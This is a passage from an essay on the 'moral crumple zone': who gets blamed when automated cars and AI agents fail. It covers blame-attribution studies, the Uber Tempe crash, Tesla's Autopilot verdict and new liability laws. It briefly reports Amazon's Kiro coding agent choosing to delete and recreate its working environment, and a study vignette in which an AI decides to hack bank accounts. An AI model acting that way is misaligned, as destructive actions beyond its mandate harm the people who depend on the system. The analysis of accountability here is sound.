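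Blame can also shift from the human to the machine. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), 300 participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high involvement by an AI. As its involvement rose, the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Unlike Beckers and colleagues' participants, they took account of the human's loss of control, possibly because the scenarios stated how much authority the human had. By contrast, a driver with a steering wheel appears to be in charge even after an hour of supervision has dulled their attention.

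AI agents carry out tasks with little or no approval of each step. When one causes harm, how people assign blame depends a lot on who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI to make money. The AI decided to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 78.4 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45. In a second study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 86.7 and the AI 47.4.

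In the first result, people clearly did not treat the nearest human as a moral crumple zone. But that user had set a harmless goal and was not supervising the agent, so, unlike a backup driver, the user had not missed a chance to intervene. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause but did not change their view of the AI's part. If the same is true of real accidents, news reports that describe the developer's role could lead people to blame the operator somewhat less.

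Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible supervisors themselves feel. They had 274 people watch over a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or only one of them available. The researchers made the drone crash in the last emergency whatever the participant chose. People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, but having two options instead of six made no significant difference.

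The abstract reports that participants' judgments of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. The results section reports the same for the developer, but a significant difference for the AI between people with one option and those with six. So the experiment is good evidence about how supervisors see themselves, but it leaves unclear whether they shift responsibility to the machine. It also points to an uncomfortable design choice, because people with one option made the best decisions, but their approval was little more than a formality, since the AI had left them only the right answer.

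### Do people praise the machine?

Most of this research is about blame, but Elish and Hwang's title is also about praise. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested both with 746 participants. In their story, a driver at a junction in poor visibility had an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility on a 200-point scale.

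Participants held the assistant 86 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one, while the driver's rating hardly changed. After a crash, they rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant, but when there was no crash they rated the two about equally. This is the closest experimental result to "praise the machine, punish the human". The researchers recruited separate groups for the two outcomes, one after the other, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

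But participants did assign some of the blame to the AI assistant. They called it a tool but did not treat it like an ordinary one. After a crash, they held the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been switched on. In a follow-up with 194 people, a warning device without AI did not significantly reduce how responsible they held the driver.

Giving credit to a machine is different from denying credit to the person who used it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, studied only the second, with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. Robin had written it by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was either helpful or full of harmful disinformation.

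Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit for a helpful post by about 25 points out of 100 in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore. For a harmful post, using the model did not significantly change the blame in the United States or China, and it added about 11 points in Britain. Robin therefore got less credit for good results but no less blame for bad ones. These results do not show that people praised the machine, because participants rated only Robin. The missing credit might have gone to the AI, to its makers or to nobody. When the model was trained on Robin's own writing, credit was not significantly lower than for a post written by hand, which suggests that people were looking for Robin's own effort and ideas.

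According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper on accountability in work shared with AI, who gets credit also depends on the type and amount of the AI's contribution and how much initiative it took. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that describing an AI as a tool or as an agent changed how people divided credit and responsibility. This gives some reason to think that press coverage like the 1947 story about "the Brain" could influence judgments of blame, a link that Elish and Hwang assumed but did not test.

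### When the AI cannot be at fault

In most of these experiments participants could blame the machine itself, but a court cannot, because an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, looked at where that blame goes when the AI cannot be held at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping scam and a loss of data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and about 36% gave the AI some. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

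When the researchers removed the AI from the list, the company did not always take over its share of the blame. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. The range is wide because it depends on how the researchers calculated the shift, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

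## Who has answered for failures of automated cars and AI agents?

Elish and Hwang predicted that liability would fall on the "operator (or rather, overseer)" of a driverless car, even while its marketing presented the car as autonomous. They reasoned that "when the vehicle performs exactly as designed, the liability remains with the operator", so the hardest test of their prediction is a crash in which the car did roughly what its designers intended.

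### Two speeding tickets

Besides aviation, the forecast rested on two American cases about cruise control. In *State v. Packin* (1969), Milton Packin said he had set his newly repaired cruise control to 50 miles per hour and the car then "took off". The Superior Court of New Jersey upheld his conviction for driving at 69, reasoning that he only had to touch the brake to disengage the device and that a driver could not escape a legal duty by delegating it to a machine.

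In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Court of Appeals of Kansas case, Keith Baker offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating, and that pressing the off and coast buttons and tapping the brakes had not worked immediately. He still lost, although the penalty was only $10 and costs. The court said that unexpected brake or throttle failure would be different because those parts are essential to the car, whereas Baker had chosen to give some of his control to an optional device.

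Elish and Hwang describe the Kansas case carelessly. They say Baker argued that he had not intended to speed, but Baker conceded that intent was irrelevant and argued that his speeding was not a voluntary act. Their footnote gives the citation for a different case, *Baker v. State*, Vermont's 1999 ruling on the rights of same-sex couples.

A bigger problem is that the two cases can support little. Both were prosecutions for an offence that requires no intent. Nobody was hurt, and neither court had to decide whether the maker of a cruise control owed anyone money. The Kansas court's distinction also does not work for a driverless car, because the driving software is as essential as the brakes.

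Elish and Hwang acknowledged that cruise control only holds a speed the driver has chosen, while a driverless car would make far more complicated calculations and change its own course. They also noted a "substantial exception" in Toyota, which had paid settlements over cars that accelerated unintentionally but denied designing them negligently.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Elish opened her 2019 article with the crash.

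The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before classifying her for a while as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was.

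The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, without alerting the operator, because engineers were worried about false alarms that would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

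The misclassification was a failure of the software, but the delay, the silence and the weak braking were design decisions. Uber relied on Vasquez to make up for them. She was looking down towards a phone until about a second before the impact, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Yet it called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means Uber could have predicted it. As in the 1934 Electra report, investigators documented an organisation's failings but ranked them below the mistake of the person at the controls.

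Criminal law separated the two even more sharply. Because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) decided whether to charge the company. Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that the Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The authorities said she had been watching a television show, while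 her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program that Uber's employees used for work.

Uber faced financial and regulatory consequences. Reuters reported less than two weeks after the crash that the company had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state. Only Vasquez received a criminal punishment, so the forecast fits the criminal case well but the rest of the outcome poorly. Vasquez is also an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a real chance to prevent the death, even if Uber had given her a job that people do badly.

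### Tesla and the dropped phone

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. Tesla has defended itself in lawsuits over Autopilot by blaming the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That defence worked in the first trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

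*Benavides v. Tesla* went differently. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Neither victim had chosen to use Autopilot, unlike a driver who sues over his own crash.

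In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owed a third of that, roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

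The victims' lawyers said that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. None of this required proof that a part had broken. The jury treated the design itself as the defect. Villasenor had expected in 2014 that such cases would go this way, while Elish and Hwang had thought existing law would probably not treat a design as the defect. Jurors also heard evidence against Tesla from its own marketing, which had praised Autopilot.

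Tesla's supporters have a serious argument. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups point out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. They say that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the missing features were not standard in the industry, and that extra braking could have caused new accidents by reacting to hazards that weren't there. They also argue that makers will stop offering helpful features if they have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses one. But a camera would have addressed the risk of driver inattention, and McGee's foot on the pedal does not explain why Tesla let people use Autopilot where it was not designed to work.

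The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court that month to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for driver-assistance systems failed in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

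One verdict under appeal cannot show what juries usually do. These plaintiffs also had help that most will not have, from an independent researcher who recovered crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist. The judge later sanctioned the company. As in the older autopilot lawsuits, the result depended heavily on who could reconstruct what the machine had done. Drivers still face prosecution. In 2022 California charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people.

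### Nobody at the wheel

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to hold legally responsible, and the company both answers for their failures and claims credit for their safety. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) also reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

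The restriction is a regulator's decision about safety, so it does not settle who would pay after a crash. It does show how much has changed since Packin's speeding ticket. Since July 2026 a California law, AB 1777, has let police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Elish and Hwang expected an "overseer" in every car, so their forecast has little bearing on a car that carries only passengers. It is still relevant to the remote staff who advise such cars, since a company could try to blame them instead.

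### Three laws and the 2015 proposal

No major law has adopted Elish and Hwang's proposal of strict liability even when a car has no defect, but three recent laws deal with parts of the same problem.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to protecting the operator. It applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to regulators for how the car drives and can be fined. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

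An older British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays, and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, but it needs an ordinary legal claim, which usually means showing fault or a defect. Victims get roughly the result Elish and Hwang wanted, but it is less certain that the maker will bear the cost.

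The British immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user fails to do so in the time allowed. The Act requires the warning to leave enough time to prepare, and the car to cope safely if nobody responds, so the fairness of the rule will depend on how regulators set those times. A driver using a system like Autopilot gets no immunity, but the Act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself, which addresses the gap between advertising and liability. In 2025 the government aimed to have the full regulatory system in force in the second half of 2027.

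The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it should disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These presumptions would help people like the autopilot claimants who could not show what had failed.

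Makers also stay responsible for software updates under their control. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the maker still owes the victim the full amount. Under that rule, a driver's distraction, like McGee's, would not reduce what a carmaker owed to the people he hit.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new liability, so the injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. Defendants can also still argue that another person, such as the operator, was at fault.

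### When an AI agent does the damage

An employee who approves an AI agent's work can end up in much the same position as a driver supervising an automated car. A coding agent can propose more changes in an hour than a person can properly check in a day. If one of those changes later destroys a database, the employee will be on record as having approved it.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. Federal rules make one pilot responsible for each flight, and that pilot has a licence and years of training, whereas nobody needs a licence to supervise an AI agent. One company may have trained the model, another may have built it into a product, and a third may have given that product access to its systems. Often nobody is watching when the agent acts. The nearest human may then be whoever wrote the instructions or set the permissions days earlier.

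In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour disruption at the company's cloud business the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the disruption affected only a cost-tracking service for cloud customers in one region.

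Amazon had a point in calling the incident user error, since a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand. But Amazon had made the tool, employed the engineer and owned the system, so a mistake in its access controls was also a failure of the company's safeguards. Amazon seems to have accepted this, because it later required a second person to review such access. Calling the incident user error also protected a product that Amazon sells to other businesses, the benefit Elish's metaphor describes. No public body investigated the disruption the way the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, so outsiders have to rely on anonymous sources and Amazon's account.

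The new laws would do little in a case like this. The EU directive compensates individuals for injuries and for damage to private property and data, but does not cover a business whose systems an agent has wrecked. Who pays will usually depend on the contracts between the companies, which the seller of the agent often writes.

### Blaming the agent instead

Some critics worry about the opposite evasion, in which a company says the agent acted on its own and nobody is responsible. An article on AIhub calls "autonomous behavior" a "terminal explanation", one that seems to account for a failure without identifying anyone who should answer for it. When an agent deletes a live system, the article argues, a human has defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and calling the deletion the machine's decision hides those choices.

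In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay the customer. A California law, AB 316, now rules out a similar argument in that state's courts.

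Both worries can be justified, because a company can choose whichever explanation suits it. Amazon blamed a user, and Air Canada blamed the software. Both explanations drew attention away from the organisation that had deployed the system.

One answer is to require a named human to be responsible for each agent. That makes it harder for everyone to deny responsibility and gives someone a reason to check what the agent is doing. Elish and Hwang had some sympathy with this view. They wrote that "there is always a human actor" and wanted the law to find the whole network of people behind a machine. But if the company names a junior employee who can neither understand the agent nor stop it, it has only appointed someone to take the blame.

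The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to guard against that in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Makers must also help these overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much.

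Knowing about that tendency may not be enough to overcome it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable and let the agencies and companies behind them avoid responsibility. He proposed instead that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before the system goes into use.
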